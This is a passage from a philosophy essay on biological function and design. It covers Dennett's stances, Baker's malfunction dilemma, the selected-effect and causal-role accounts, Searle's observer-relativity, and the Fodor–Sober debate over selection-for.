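Von Bülow (2014) gives reasons to doubt that claim in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*. An archaeologist who digs up the head of a hammer can infer the shape of one end of the missing handle from the shape of the hole, since the two probably once fitted together to make a working hammer. A palaeontologist infers the build of an extinct animal from a single fossil bone in the same way. Neither inference depends on what anyone believed. Von Bülow thinks that someone who makes predictions by ascribing a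 function to a thing assumes that its features are suited to one another and to producing some effect, and that it produces that effect or once did. He thinks ascribing beliefs to nature adds nothing to this.

"Suit" can mean simply that the features produce the effect more reliably than the available alternatives would. Nobody needs to have aimed at that, which answers the objection Ratcliffe might make that "suit" is already a word for what a designer aims at. His argument therefore counts more against Dennett than against the design stance. Dennett could escape it by saying that intentional language helps biologists discover what natural selection favoured, but what it favoured doesn't depend on the language, though in 1993 he was unwilling to say this.

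### Baker's dilemma about malfunction

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raises a different objection to Dennett's scheme in *Saving Belief* (1987). According to Vermaas and colleagues, she starts by separating features of a thing that depend on somebody's strategy for predicting it from features that do not. Water freezes at 0 °C no matter how anyone predicts its behaviour, but on Dennett's theory a person's belief that water freezes at 0 °C depends on the intentional stance. Baker then asks whether malfunction depends on such a strategy. The design stance is useful only while a thing is working, so the difference between working and malfunctioning is part of what justifies using the stance.

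For artefacts, the intentional stance seems clearly more basic. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, proposes that an artefact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function even though a competent operator is trying to use it for that purpose, in conditions for which it was designed. A car with an empty tank is therefore not malfunctioning, nor is a computer that a two-year-old cannot operate. The function must also be physically possible, so a perpetual-motion machine that stops isn't malfunctioning. Whether something counts as a malfunction thus depends on what people intended. Baker insists that malfunctions are still real. A car's brakes really do fail, although nothing would be a brake in a world without intentions.

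A leaking heart valve is a harder case, because it has no operator and no intended use. If its malfunction also depends on the intentional stance, then so does the design of organisms. This contradicts Dennett's view that natural selection produced that design, and it collapses the design level into the intentional one. If the valve's malfunction doesn't depend on any stance, then organisms and artefacts need different treatment, although Dennett wants to treat them alike. He could still do so by making the malfunction of artefacts independent of any stance too, but Baker thinks that the design level would then collapse into the physical one.

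On the first alternative, Dennett's difficulty would be that the valve's function could not exist without a prior mind, and so could not explain minds. Baker's view that malfunctions are real does not remove this difficulty, because a function can be real and still depend on a mind.

The second alternative is less threatening than it looks. The same general account of malfunction, failure to do what a thing was designed to do, can cover organisms and artefacts even if different facts determine what each was designed to do. For the valve, it might be which effects natural selection favoured, and for the brakes, it is what the engineers intended. If Millikan is right, the engineers got their ability to intend anything from natural selection, so the two cases have a common origin.

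"Collapse into the physical" also seems to have two possible meanings when applied to the design level. It might mean that physical facts, including facts about the past, determine what is malfunctioning, which a materialist would welcome. Or it might mean that we could stop talking about function and describe everything in the language of physics, but that no more follows here than it did for the sale of a painting at auction. Baker's dilemma does show that Dennett needs to explain how natural selection could make one of a valve's effects its function, and so make leaking a failure. If he can't, only the dilemma's first alternative remains.

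### Splitting the design stance in two

Vermaas and colleagues suggest that these critics disagree partly because "the design stance" covers two different strategies. In what they call the teleological design stance, the predictor assumes that a thing has a purpose and that its parts have functions that serve that purpose, but makes no assumption about a designer. In the intentional designer stance, the predictor also assumes that a rational agent gave the thing its purpose and its parts their functions.

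Vermaas and colleagues use a light switch to distinguish two stances. An electrician repairing the switch takes the intentional designer stance. She assumes that its makers meant it to close a circuit and turn on a lamp, and she can use what she knows of their aims and working habits to predict what she will find behind the cover. Now suppose that gas leaks into the room, somebody presses the switch, and a spark sets off an explosion. An investigator who concludes that the switch functioned as a detonator takes the teleological design stance. She uses this function to explain the explosion without supposing that anybody designed the switch to cause it.

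With the two strategies separated, it is possible to rank the stances by how much each requires the predictor to assume. The physical stance requires least. The teleological design stance adds purposes and functions, and the intentional stance adds beliefs and rational action. The intentional designer stance requires most, since it involves both a thing with functions and a rational agent who gave it them. One design stance therefore comes before the intentional stance and the other comes after it. (Vermaas and colleagues also mention a tidier alternative, which is to keep Dennett's original three and treat the intentional designer stance as a combination of two of them.)

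They think this split answers Ratcliffe and removes the conflict with Millikan. Millikan's conclusion would mean only that the intentional stance presupposes the teleological design stance, which Dennett can accept. Ratcliffe would be right that the intentional designer stance involves a designer's intentions, but this is obvious and does not affect the teleological design stance. By their own account, however, the split does not resolve Baker's dilemma. They apply both design stances to organisms as well as artefacts, so Baker can ask of each whether malfunction depends on somebody's intentions.

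### Functions that an observer assigns

The teleological design stance can avoid designers only if some functions don't come from designers. Vermaas and colleagues borrow an account of such functions from the American philosopher John Searle. He holds that a function is a capacity that an agent assigns to a part of a thing, relative to purposes or values that the agent imposes on the whole. In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes that somebody else has assigned the function, while in the teleological design stance she assigns it herself. The switch is a detonator because the investigator, who is interested in the explosion, has assigned it that function.

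This is harmless in an accident report, and harmless for a materialist who claims only that talk of functions is useful for making predictions. But it doesn't help a materialist who hopes to explain minds by the design of brains, because it replaces the designer with an observer who has goals and values of her own. If a heart has a function only because somebody assigns it one, then hearts had no functions before there was somebody to assign them, and functions played no part in producing the first minds. Ratcliffe could restate his objection with the biologist in place of the designer.

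Functions of this kind don't fit Millikan's argument either. Deciding to treat some ink marks as a map of Stockholm doesn't make it more likely that the hidden part of the sheet shows the rest of the city. Somebody must actually have drawn a map. Millikan's argument likewise needs an animal's design to have happened in the past, rather than being added by an observer now. Vermaas and colleagues can reconcile her with Dennett only by giving "design" a meaning that would undermine her argument.

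Vermaas and colleagues could reply that observers are not free to assign whatever functions they like. On their reading of Dennett, a predictor settles on the purposes and functions that lead to successful predictions, rather than deciding in advance what a thing is for. A biologist who decided that the heart was for making a thumping noise would do badly at predicting its structure, since the noise gives no reason to expect valves. But then something about hearts must make pumping the better choice, and a materialist needs that fact. Vermaas and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that a thing may have its functional structure "through natural selection". A materialist can accept their distinction between the two design stances without accepting Searle's account of function, but must then say what makes it true that hearts are for pumping, whether or not anybody has ever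 thought so.

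## How can something have a function if nobody designed it?

Physicians explained organs by their functions long before anyone knew how organs came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes how Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, ranked such explanations above purely mechanical ones. Galen credited the body's arrangement to a wise maker. A materialist who agrees with him that hearts are for pumping needs another account of what makes this true, one that explains why a heart's function is pumping rather than something else it does, such as making a thumping noise. Philosophers have mostly looked for this account either in what earlier hearts did or in what a heart now contributes to the body.

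### What earlier hearts did

In 1973, the American philosopher Larry Wright published a definition of function that changed the direction of the debate, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993) in *Functions*. On Wright's definition, hearts are for pumping if they pump as a result of being there and are there because they pump. Hearts also thump as a result of being there, but that isn't why they are there. The definition is puzzling, though, because a heart has to exist before it can pump, so it's unclear how the pumping could explain why the heart is there.

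Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, looks to earlier generations for the answer. Earlier hearts pumped, and this helped to bring later hearts into existence. (Wright himself resisted this reading. Millikan complains that he never explained how a fact about what hearts do now could cause them to be here now.) Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a similar account of biological functions. In simplified form, a trait has the selected-effect function of doing F if:

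1. earlier instances of the trait did F;
2. doing F helped the organisms that had the trait to survive and reproduce;
3. the trait exists today partly because of that help, since those organisms passed on the genes for it.

Pumping and thumping both meet the first condition, because ancestral hearts did both, but only pumping meets the other two. An animal whose heart pumped silently would have left about as many descendants as one whose heart also thumped, but an animal whose heart thumped without pumping blood would have left none.

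An organ's function depends on how it helped in the past, which may differ from how it helps now. Heart sounds help people to survive today because doctors use them in diagnosis, but hearts were not selected for making sounds, so that is not their function. The appendix, by contrast, has lost a benefit it once had. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe it as a home for bacteria that helped our distant ancestors to digest cellulose. Whether it still has that function depends on how recent the selection must be. Garson, a philosopher of biology who defends the selected-effect account, requires recent selection, so on his version an organ can lose its function. The cutoff for "recent" seems to be partly a matter of choice.

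Garson also extends the account to things that no organism inherits. An infant may learn by trial and error that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one. The infant keeps the piercing cry because it works, and Garson thinks this is enough to give the cry a function, although nothing has reproduced. This would help Millikan with beliefs and habits that people acquire during their lives. But persistence alone can't be enough. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks that the function of a rock's hardness is to resist erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring the competing items to form a population. His extension therefore depends on explaining why neurons or habits form a population and rocks do not.

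### What a heart contributes now

The American philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that ignores history. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) starts from how scientists explain what a complicated system can do. A factory can make a car because each worker or machine on the assembly line can do a simpler job, and the jobs are organised so that a car comes out at the end. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities we cite to explain what the line can do. Even if he can whistle, whistling isn't his function there, because it plays no part in the explanation.

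A part of a system has the causal-role function of doing F, relative to an explanation of something the system can do, if the part can do F and that ability is part of what makes the explanation succeed. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system can carry oxygen and remove waste, because its ability to pump is part of that explanation.

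This definition has more trouble with the heart's noise. Cummins imagines someone explaining the circulatory system's characteristic sound by the noise each part makes, including the heart's throb. The explanation is correct, so the definition seems to make throbbing one of the heart's functions. Cummins replies that such an explanation has little point, because it only combines small noises into a larger one. Functional explanation is worth giving when simple abilities, suitably organised, add up to a much more sophisticated one, as when a machine that stores ones and zeros can solve problems in logic. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

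The two accounts disagree about a baby's heart that is too malformed to pump. On the selected-effect account, the heart's function is still to pump, because it grew from genes that spread by building hearts that pumped, so it is failing to perform its function. On Cummins's definition, a heart that can't pump doesn't have pumping as its function, so it isn't failing at anything.

A defender of Cummins might say that we call the heart defective because it resembles hearts that work. Millikan doubts that resemblance is enough. Driftwood that looks just like an oar isn't a defective oar if it can't row a boat. We also can't always set the standard by what typical members of a kind do, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

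A drawback of Millikan's account is that Swampman, an accidental copy of a person, would have a heart that pumped blood but didn't have the function of pumping it. Cummins's definition gives the copy's heart the same causal-role function as anyone else's. Millikan accepts this consequence of her view. She compares the accidental heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means.

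Cummins also objects that natural selection can't explain why an organ is there. An animal has the organs that its genes specify, and mutations change those genes whether or not the change is useful. Selection can't create a genetic plan, he says, only eliminate bad ones. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps excess water out of some single-celled organisms in fresh water. Marine species have the sac too, presumably for the same genetic reason, although they face the opposite problem.

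He is right about how a mutation first arises, but the selected-effect account is about why a trait is still around. Garson claims only that past selection helps explain why a population has a trait today. Selection also affects which organs can arise later. A heart is the product of many mutations, and when one spreads, later mutations can improve on the better heart it produced.

Both notions of function are useful. Millikan observes that, on Cummins's account, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, because they do so in the water cycle. She accepts that clouds function as rain-makers but denies that they have a purpose. Garson, following Neander, thinks that biologists use "function" in both ways and sometimes confuse them. Causal roles are enough to explain how blood circulates. But a materialist who wants to explain mistakes, including false beliefs, also needs a standard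 that a thing can fail to meet, and causal roles don't supply one.

### Reasons that nobody had

Dennett describes the arrival of purposes as a change in the questions we can answer. In a 2014 essay quoted in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015), he distinguishes "how come?", which we answer by describing the process that produced something, from "what for?", which we answer by giving a reason. On his view, evolution "starts with how come and arrives at what for". A lifeless planet has causes but no reasons, but once things copy themselves and some variants do better than others, there is a reason why the successful ones are as they are, even though at first nobody exists to give it.

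Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. For example, some birds that nest on the ground flutter away from an approaching predator as if they had a broken wing. The predator chases the bird and misses the chicks. If a person did this, we would assume she had reasoned it through: the predator will find my young unless I distract it, it will follow me only if it thinks it can catch me, and it will think so if I seem unable to fly. Dennett doubts that any bird thinks this. The bird may just feel an urge to flap about. But the reasoning explains why the behaviour evolved, because birds that behaved this way lost fewer chicks.

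A rationale of this kind can also support predictions. Some moths have wing spots that look like eyes and startle predators. If the spots are for startling predators, Dennett says, we shouldn't expect to find them on moths whose only predators are bats, which would hardly notice them.

Dennett calls the general pattern competence without comprehension. The bird is good at deceiving predators without understanding deception, and natural selection is good at improving designs without understanding what it is doing. Selection can look intelligent because its failures disappear. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett suggests that evolution may have tried all the stupid moves as well as the clever ones, but we see only the descendants of the successes.

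Dennett thinks these reasons existed before anyone thought of them, just as asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists. Benzon accepts the account of the bird but objects to the name "free-floating rationale", which he thinks turns an idea into a thing. He would rather say that the rationale is a concept of ours that corresponds to a pattern among birds, chicks and predators. Dennett could give up the name without losing much. Predators followed the fluttering birds, and their chicks, which inherited the behaviour, survived. This is enough to give the fluttering a selected-effect function, and it was true before anybody described it. The rationale adds a comparison with alternatives such as sitting still, and an explanation of why fluttering worked better.

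### Why does a bird lay four eggs?

Biologists can find out what these reasons were even though nobody had them. An adaptationist begins by assuming that a trait is there because it was good for something, and then tries to work out what. Dennett's example is a bird that lays four eggs. The adaptationist supposes that four is better than three or five and asks what would make that true. Relevant factors include the energy eggs require, the food supply and each chick's chance of survival.

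Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chick's chance of leaving the nest alive falls from 80 per cent with three chicks to 70 per cent with four and 50 per cent with five. Three eggs then give an average of 2.4 surviving young, four give 2.8 and five give 2.5. Four is best, and the proposed reason is that parents can't find enough food for five. Researchers test this by adding a fifth egg to some nests, and find that 60 per cent of the chicks in these nests survive, an average of 3.0 per nest. The prediction was wrong, and the birds would apparently do better with five eggs.

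The adaptationist then asks what the calculation left out. Perhaps raising five chicks exhausts the parents. If half of the birds that raise four survive each year, they have two breeding seasons on average and raise 5.6 young in their lives. If only 40 per cent of the birds that raise five survive each year, they have about 1.7 seasons and raise 5.0, so four is best again. This explanation predicts that fewer of the parents with an extra chick will return the following spring, and it is wrong too if they return as often as the others.

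In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this way of working, comparing adaptationists to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best and that noses exist to hold up spectacles. As Dennett reports it, they complained that someone can always invent a plausible story about what a trait is for, so its plausibility doesn't show that it is true. Dennett agrees, but replies that a story about one trait has consequences elsewhere, which researchers can check. He thinks biologists learn little when every prediction succeeds, and that the failures lead them to something they had missed.

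This reply defends particular explanations, such as the one about exhausted parents, better than it defends the assumption behind them. If biologists respond to every failed explanation only by looking for another benefit, no result could show that four eggs had no particular advantage. The birds might lay four because their ancestors did so in a place with less food, and too little time has passed for the number to change. Dennett accepts that harmful traits sometimes spread and that the way embryos grow limits what selection can produce. He says biologists assume good design because they can't interpret organisms without some such assumption, not because they believe evolution always achieves it. That justifies starting with the assumption, but to conclude that four eggs were an advantage, a biologist should also test explanations that don't involve one, for instance by checking whether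 related species lay four eggs wherever they live.

Dennett doesn't think the difficulty of such cases is a reason to give up talk of function. Anyone who says that an eagle's wings are for flying is committed to the view that natural selection favours some effects of a trait over others, or in the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, that there is selection *for* features as well as selection *of* them. (Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection could make this distinction.)

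### The hidden bioengineers

In the 1990 paper, Dennett uses a thought experiment to examine how much it matters to a trait's function that no mind was involved in its history. He imagines a world in which intelligent engineers have interfered with evolution for ages, breeding and altering wild organisms for reasons they worked out in advance, and have hidden what they did. He asks whether biologists in that world could distinguish the engineers' products from those of natural selection.

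Biologists trying to tell whether people designed an organism might be lucky enough to find a signature. Dennett mentions a Houston company, NovaGene, that wrote an approximation of its trademark into the unused DNA of its products. A design that could have arisen only through a series of harmful steps would also be suspicious, because natural selection, unlike a breeder, can't favor a change that is harmful now for the sake of a later benefit. But an improbable mutation might have produced the design without those steps. Dennett also imagines Martian biologists who receive four animals from Earth (a cheetah, a barn swallow, a Pekingese and a laying hen) and have to work out which ones people bred. The hen's neglect of her eggs might suggest that she was bred. But the swallow nests in buildings, so the Martians might take it for a pet, and breeders have given greyhounds many of the features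 that make a cheetah look wild. Every biologist Dennett asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no certain marks.

Dennett denies that this is a concession to creationists. The theory of natural selection shows how organisms could have arisen without a designer, and it doesn't depend on proof that nobody ever interfered. If engineers had interfered, natural selection could also explain how those engineers arose.

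Dennett draws the more radical conclusion that we must stop assuming "What is it for?" always has one determinate right answer. We can often work out the rationale of a design without knowing whether anyone ever had it in mind, and he thinks that knowing the history wouldn't settle what the rationale was. He even says that we can judge function more reliably by ignoring the fossil record, just as we can by ignoring an inventor's records. (Whether an inventor's intentions settle what an artefact is for is a separate dispute.)

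The thought experiment supports the idea of a free-floating rationale, since a wing's function needn't depend on anyone's having thought of it. But it doesn't show that history is irrelevant. In both of its histories, wings spread because they helped birds to fly, and the only difference is whether engineers had thought of this. Millikan would therefore say that the wings are for flying in both. Dennett would need two histories that favoured different effects. If engineers gave a bird red feathers because they liked the colour, and the feathers now happened to frighten hawks, Millikan would look to the engineers' purpose, at least until frightening hawks had helped the feathers to spread. Dennett would give more weight to what the feathers are good for now.

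A fact about the past can also determine something's function even if nobody can discover that fact. Dennett's own examples rely on history. He says the broken-wing display is for deceiving predators because that is why it evolved. If he counted only present usefulness, he would have trouble explaining why the noise of the heart didn't acquire a function when doctors began to listen to it.

### Searle on the values behind a function

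John Searle thinks all these accounts are mistaken in treating functions as part of nature itself. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) distinguishes features that things have independently of observers, such as a screwdriver's mass, from features they have only relative to observers, such as being a screwdriver. He thinks functions are always of the second kind. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood and that this keeps the animal alive. When we call pumping the heart's *function*, we place these facts within a set of values rather than discover a further fact, because we take survival to be good. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better.

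Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, replies that Searle confuses what is true with what is worth knowing. Weber thinks that a statement about function is incomplete until it specifies a goal state, such as survival or the circulation of blood. The complete statement means that the goal state depends on what the part does. Survival depends on the heart's pumping whether or not anybody values survival, though biologists might lose interest in that fact if nobody did.

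Defining functions relative to goal states makes them objective, but it also allows a great many of them. The heart's thumping has a function relative to the goal state of a noisy chest. Weber accepts that all such functions exist but thinks most of them are uninteresting. However, if our interests pick out survival from the other goal states, Searle can say that they also make pumping *the* function of the heart. The selected-effect account has a better answer, because hearts exist today as a result of their pumping, and thumping would not have made them spread, whatever anybody values.

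One of Searle's objections to that account is that the heart would still have the function of pumping blood if Darwin's theory turned out to be false, so the word "function" can't refer to a history of selection. Critics often make a similar point about William Harvey, who described the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. She compares her definition to the discovery that water is H₂O, which was true before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Neander thinks the account can also work as an analysis of what biologists mean by the word.

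Searle also objects that colds exist because they spread germs, and yet spreading germs isn't the function of a cold. Under Neander's definition, a cold has no function for the person who is ill, because the function of a part of an organism depends on what it did for that organism's ancestors, and colds did nothing for ours. A virus's ability to make people sneeze may well have the function of spreading the virus, but that doesn't seem absurd.

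Searle also argues from language. The function of an oar is to row, and rowing consists in exerting pressure on water relative to a fixed fulcrum, but we wouldn't say that exerting such pressure is the function of an oar. "The function of" therefore creates an intensional context, and Searle takes this as a sign that functions depend on observers. But "it is a natural law that" also creates an intensional context, and laws of nature don't depend on observers.

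Searle's most serious objection is that causes can't account for better and worse. He argues that if a function is only a matter of causes, there is nothing especially functional about it, and if it involves a standard, the standard comes from us. Garson answers that calling functions normative need only mean that a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The malformed heart fits this description because of its ancestry, and nobody has to approve of hearts for it to do so. A tapeworm's hooks are an even clearer case. A doctor treating an infected patient can say that the hooks are for holding on to the gut, and that one worm's hooks are defective, while hoping that every worm in the patient dies. Searle could reply that she is temporarily judging the hooks by the worm's survival. She is, but she doesn't value its survival, and her choice of standard doesn't affect why tapeworms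 have hooks.

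## Does talk of natural selection's purposes bring a mind back in?

Dennett often writes about natural selection as if it were a person. He calls it Mother Nature and credits it with "choices" and "recognizing" reasons, usually in scare quotes. When he explains why a bird fakes a broken wing, he asks who understood the reason for the trick, since the bird didn't. His answer, which von Bülow quotes, is "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

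Dennett explains minds by the design of brains, and the design of brains by natural selection. To say which of an organ's many effects it is designed to have, he takes the intentional stance toward natural selection and asks what reason it had. The objection is that his explanation therefore needs natural selection to have a mind, even though he doesn't believe it has one. If the reason is a fiction, the design that depends on it seems to be fictional too, but if the reason is real, somebody must have had it, and the explanation of minds starts from a mind.

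Ratcliffe raised a similar worry about the concept of design, while Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, raised it about the facts of selection. If Fodor is right, the selected-effect account of function also fails, since it requires that hearts spread because they pumped blood and not because they made a thumping sound.

### Fodor's frog and his grandmother

Fodor and Dennett argued about this for more than a decade. Fodor published "Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin" in 1996, and Dennett replied the same year in "Granny Versus Mother Nature". Fodor set out his case in numbered steps in "Against Darwinism" (2008).

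He begins with a frog that snaps at passing flies and eats them. Frogs that do this leave more offspring than frogs that don't, so natural selection presumably explains the habit. But is the frog snapping at flies or at small black dots? Where frogs live, the black dots are nearly always flies, so a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the frog's state might equally be about "a fly or a pellet". A materialist may hope to answer that the state is about flies because the frog's mechanism was selected for catching flies. Fodor replies that this takes for granted the very distinction it was supposed to explain. Slightly simplified, his argument is:

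1. To explain a trait by natural selection, a biologist has to say that there was selection *for* that trait, and not merely that creatures with the trait survived.
2. "Selection for" creates an intensional context. Even if all the flies are black dots and all the black dots are flies, selection for catching flies need not be selection for catching black dots.
3. When two traits always occur together, the survivors have both, so a list of survivors can't settle which trait there was selection for. That depends on a counterfactual, a claim about which creatures would have survived if the traits had come apart.
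4. Only two things could make such a counterfactual true: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or a law about which traits win.
5. Natural selection has no intentions.
6. There are no laws about which traits win.
7. So there is no selection for one such trait rather than the other, and natural selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they do.

Fodor imagines his grandmother breeding zinnias for market to show how an agent could select for one of two traits that occur together. The plants that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind. If customers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would keep those. A real Mother Nature could settle what the frog is snapping at in the same way, but she is a fiction, and as Fodor puts it, "Nothing cramps one's causal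 powers like not existing." He adds that nobody explains why things fall by imagining a Granny Gravity who likes them to accelerate at 32 feet per second squared.

Fodor argues that there are no laws of selection because whether a trait helps depends on almost everything else. Being green helps an animal that lives among leaves, unless it also keeps mates from finding the animal. Being large isn't better in general than being small, and there are plenty of animals of both sizes. Fodor therefore thinks that biologists who explain a trait are doing something like history. Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because the mud stopped his cavalry, but there is no law about mud and battles. Similarly, small mammals may have outlasted the dinosaurs because they were small enough to steal dinosaur eggs, or because they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures when the climate changed. Fodor finds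 both explanations plausible and thinks there is no law we could use to choose between them.

Fodor writes at one point that "selected for" is "intentional, and I don't suppose that intentionality can explain itself". The "t" in "intentional" may be a spelling slip, but the charge of circularity depends on it. Step 2 shows only that the phrase is intensional, with an s, as is "it is a natural law that". Fodor needs step 4 to conclude from this that a mind is needed.

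### Sober's sorting toy

Elliott Sober, who introduced the distinction between selection of and selection for, thinks step 4 leaves out the obvious candidate, causation. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008), a reply to Fodor, defines the two terms. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Swapping one trait for another found in exactly the same individuals can make a claim about selection for false, because it can make a causal claim false. A heart's pumping keeps an animal alive, and its thumping doesn't, even if exactly the same hearts do both.

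*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) uses the example of a child's toy, a cylinder divided by disks with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. The balls inside are large and red, medium and yellow, or small and green. Suppose there are ten of each. Someone turns the toy upside down so that all the balls collect at the top end, then sets it upright and shakes it. The red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls stop in the middle, and the green balls reach the bottom. All ten balls at the bottom are both small and green, and none of the other twenty is either, so size and colour correlate equally well with reaching the bottom.

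Suppose someone paints five of the small balls red and five of the large ones green, then shakes the toy again. All ten small balls reach the bottom and none of the ten large ones do. Five of the ten green balls and five of the ten red ones get there, so the toy sorts the balls by size, and their colour has no effect.

The second trial shows that the small balls fell through in the first because they fitted the holes. They would have fallen through for the same reason even if nobody had thought of repainting them. The toy has no intentions and doesn't need any way of detecting the difference between size and colour.

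Biologists can run the same kind of trial on organisms. They could muffle an animal's heart without stopping it, or stop it pumping while it kept making noise, and see which animals died. If two genes always occur together in the wild, they can disable one and then the other in the laboratory. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who wrote the book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), accept this sort of reasoning outside biology. In an exchange in the *Boston Review* that year, they say that a drinker who wonders whether the whisky or the ice made her tipsy can try each without the other. They also accept in that exchange that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes creatures to reproduce more, but they deny that natural selection can distinguish that trait from the other. Sober replies that it doesn't have to. If pumping causes animals with hearts to leave more offspring, then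 there is selection for pumping, and no further step is needed.

Causes can matter more than intentions even when there is a breeder. Suppose Fodor's grandmother thinks she chooses zinnias for their scent, but she has a poor nose and always picks the brightest flowers. Over the years her zinnias will get brighter, and their scent may not change. She meant to select for scent, but brightness got the plants chosen and explains what they are like now. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, makes the related point that breeders are just one more part of an animal's environment. Some dogs may leave more puppies than others because of the tastes of breeders instead of the tastes of predators. On this view, breeding is a special case of natural selection in which some of the causes are people's preferences.

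### Does the toy answer Fodor?

Fodor knew about the toy and discussed a version with round and square marbles. He granted that there is a fact about what it sorts for, and said that the machine's structure makes the counterfactuals true. Sober points out that structure is neither a mind nor a law of selection, so step 4 was wrong to allow only two options. If a toy's structure can make such counterfactuals true, so can the structure of a heart, a lung or a pond.

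Fodor objected that the toy would sort a single marble the same way, whereas natural selection requires competition. This is true but doesn't help him. Competition affects whether and how quickly a useful trait spreads, but only if the trait already makes some difference to the creatures that have it.

In the 2010 book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that what a sieve selects depends on who is using it. A cook sifting flour wants what falls through, while a prospector wants the gold that stays behind. Sober agrees that someone has to stipulate whether the toy's winners are at the top or the bottom. But under either rule, the toy sorts by size, not colour. Nature also differs from the toy because nobody stipulates what happens to the winners. The animals that breed produce the next generation, and their offspring resemble them, whether or not anyone prefers that outcome.

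Fodor's other option, laws, is also more defensible than he allows. The gravitational force on the Earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, but there can still be a law of gravity, because a law can include the circumstances as variables. Sober's example is a model of sex ratios that the British statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Suppose a population has 80 males and 20 females, which mate at random and together produce 160 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the females average eight young each and the males two. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent can expect four times as many grandchildren from a daughter as from a son. There is therefore selection for producing daughters. The same reasoning holds for any population of this kind in which males outnumber females, including populations that have never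 existed, so the generalisation supports counterfactuals.

Fodor could say that this is arithmetic and not a law of nature. Sober does regard such models as mathematical truths when carefully stated, and he thinks it hardly matters whether we call them laws. He also agrees with Fodor that little can be said about what all cases of selection have in common. Fodor compares winning in evolution to getting rich. People get rich by inheritance, hard work, luck or highway robbery, so he argues that there can be no general theory of it. But someone who inherited a fortune is rich because of the inheritance, whether or not there is such a theory. A materialist who wants to know what hearts are for needs facts like that one, about what caused a particular outcome, and the toy shows that such facts don't require a mind.

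### Back to the frog

It is harder to say what a frog's visual state represents than what a heart is for. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes how philosophers have tried to settle the frog's case using Sober's distinction. A leopard frog's eyes can't distinguish a fly from any other small dark thing that moves at the right speed. If dark moving things had usually been pellets, the frog's ancestors would have gained nothing by snapping at them, and the snapping mechanism wouldn't have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the mechanism evolved for catching flies, and that the frog's state therefore means "fly".

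But the same method gives other answers. Flies helped frogs only because they were food. If flies had been inedible, frogs would have evolved to catch something else, so perhaps the state means "food", a conclusion Artiga attributes to Millikan. The philosophers Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths extended this reasoning to discredit it. Food helped only because it increased the frog's chances of reproducing, so the state means "something that increases fitness". But then every other representation that natural selection produced means the same thing, whether it concerns predators, mates or shelter, which is absurd. Artiga thinks both sides misapply Sober's distinction.

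The toy sorts the balls the same way if someone repaints them, but the colour of the flies matters to the frog. If someone paints the flies white, the frog may no longer see them, and it starves. If someone replaces the flies with black pellets, the frog snaps at them and also starves. A fly's darkness makes the tongue move and its nutrients keep the frog alive, so both are causes of the frog's success, at different points in the same process. Sober's distinction can exclude features that do nothing, such as the colour of the balls, but it can't determine which of several real causes the frog's state is about.

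So Fodor has a point about content, though a smaller one than he wanted. An engineer who built a mechanical frog could perhaps tell us what she meant it to catch. Natural selection has no intentions, so if "fly" and "food" both fit the frog's history, that history may not determine which is right. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants natural selection to give each state one precise content. It is less serious for Dennett, who doesn't think that questions about purpose or belief always have one right answer, and who would probably not expect a frog to distinguish flies from food. The problem also doesn't arise for the heart, because thumping contributed nothing to the survival of animals with hearts.

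### Dennett's answers to Fodor and Ringen

Dennett's replies to Fodor rely less on causation than Sober's do. In a 2007 letter, reprinted in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007), he appeals to spandrels, the tapering spaces left where arches meet beneath a dome. Gould and Lewontin had made them the standard example of a by-product. Dennett argues that there can be by-products only if there are adaptations for them to be by-products of, because builders chose the arches and domes, and the spandrels came with them. Fodor answered that spandrels do come free with an architect's design, but he was asking whether the distinction between adaptations and by-products still makes sense without an architect.

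He was right that Dennett's example assumed one. But Dennett had a better answer available. Arches hold up a dome and spandrels only fill gaps, and this would be true even if the building had fallen together in an earthquake, so the difference doesn't depend on anyone's choices. The architect explains why the arches are there, while in biology an organ's effects on earlier generations can explain why it is there.

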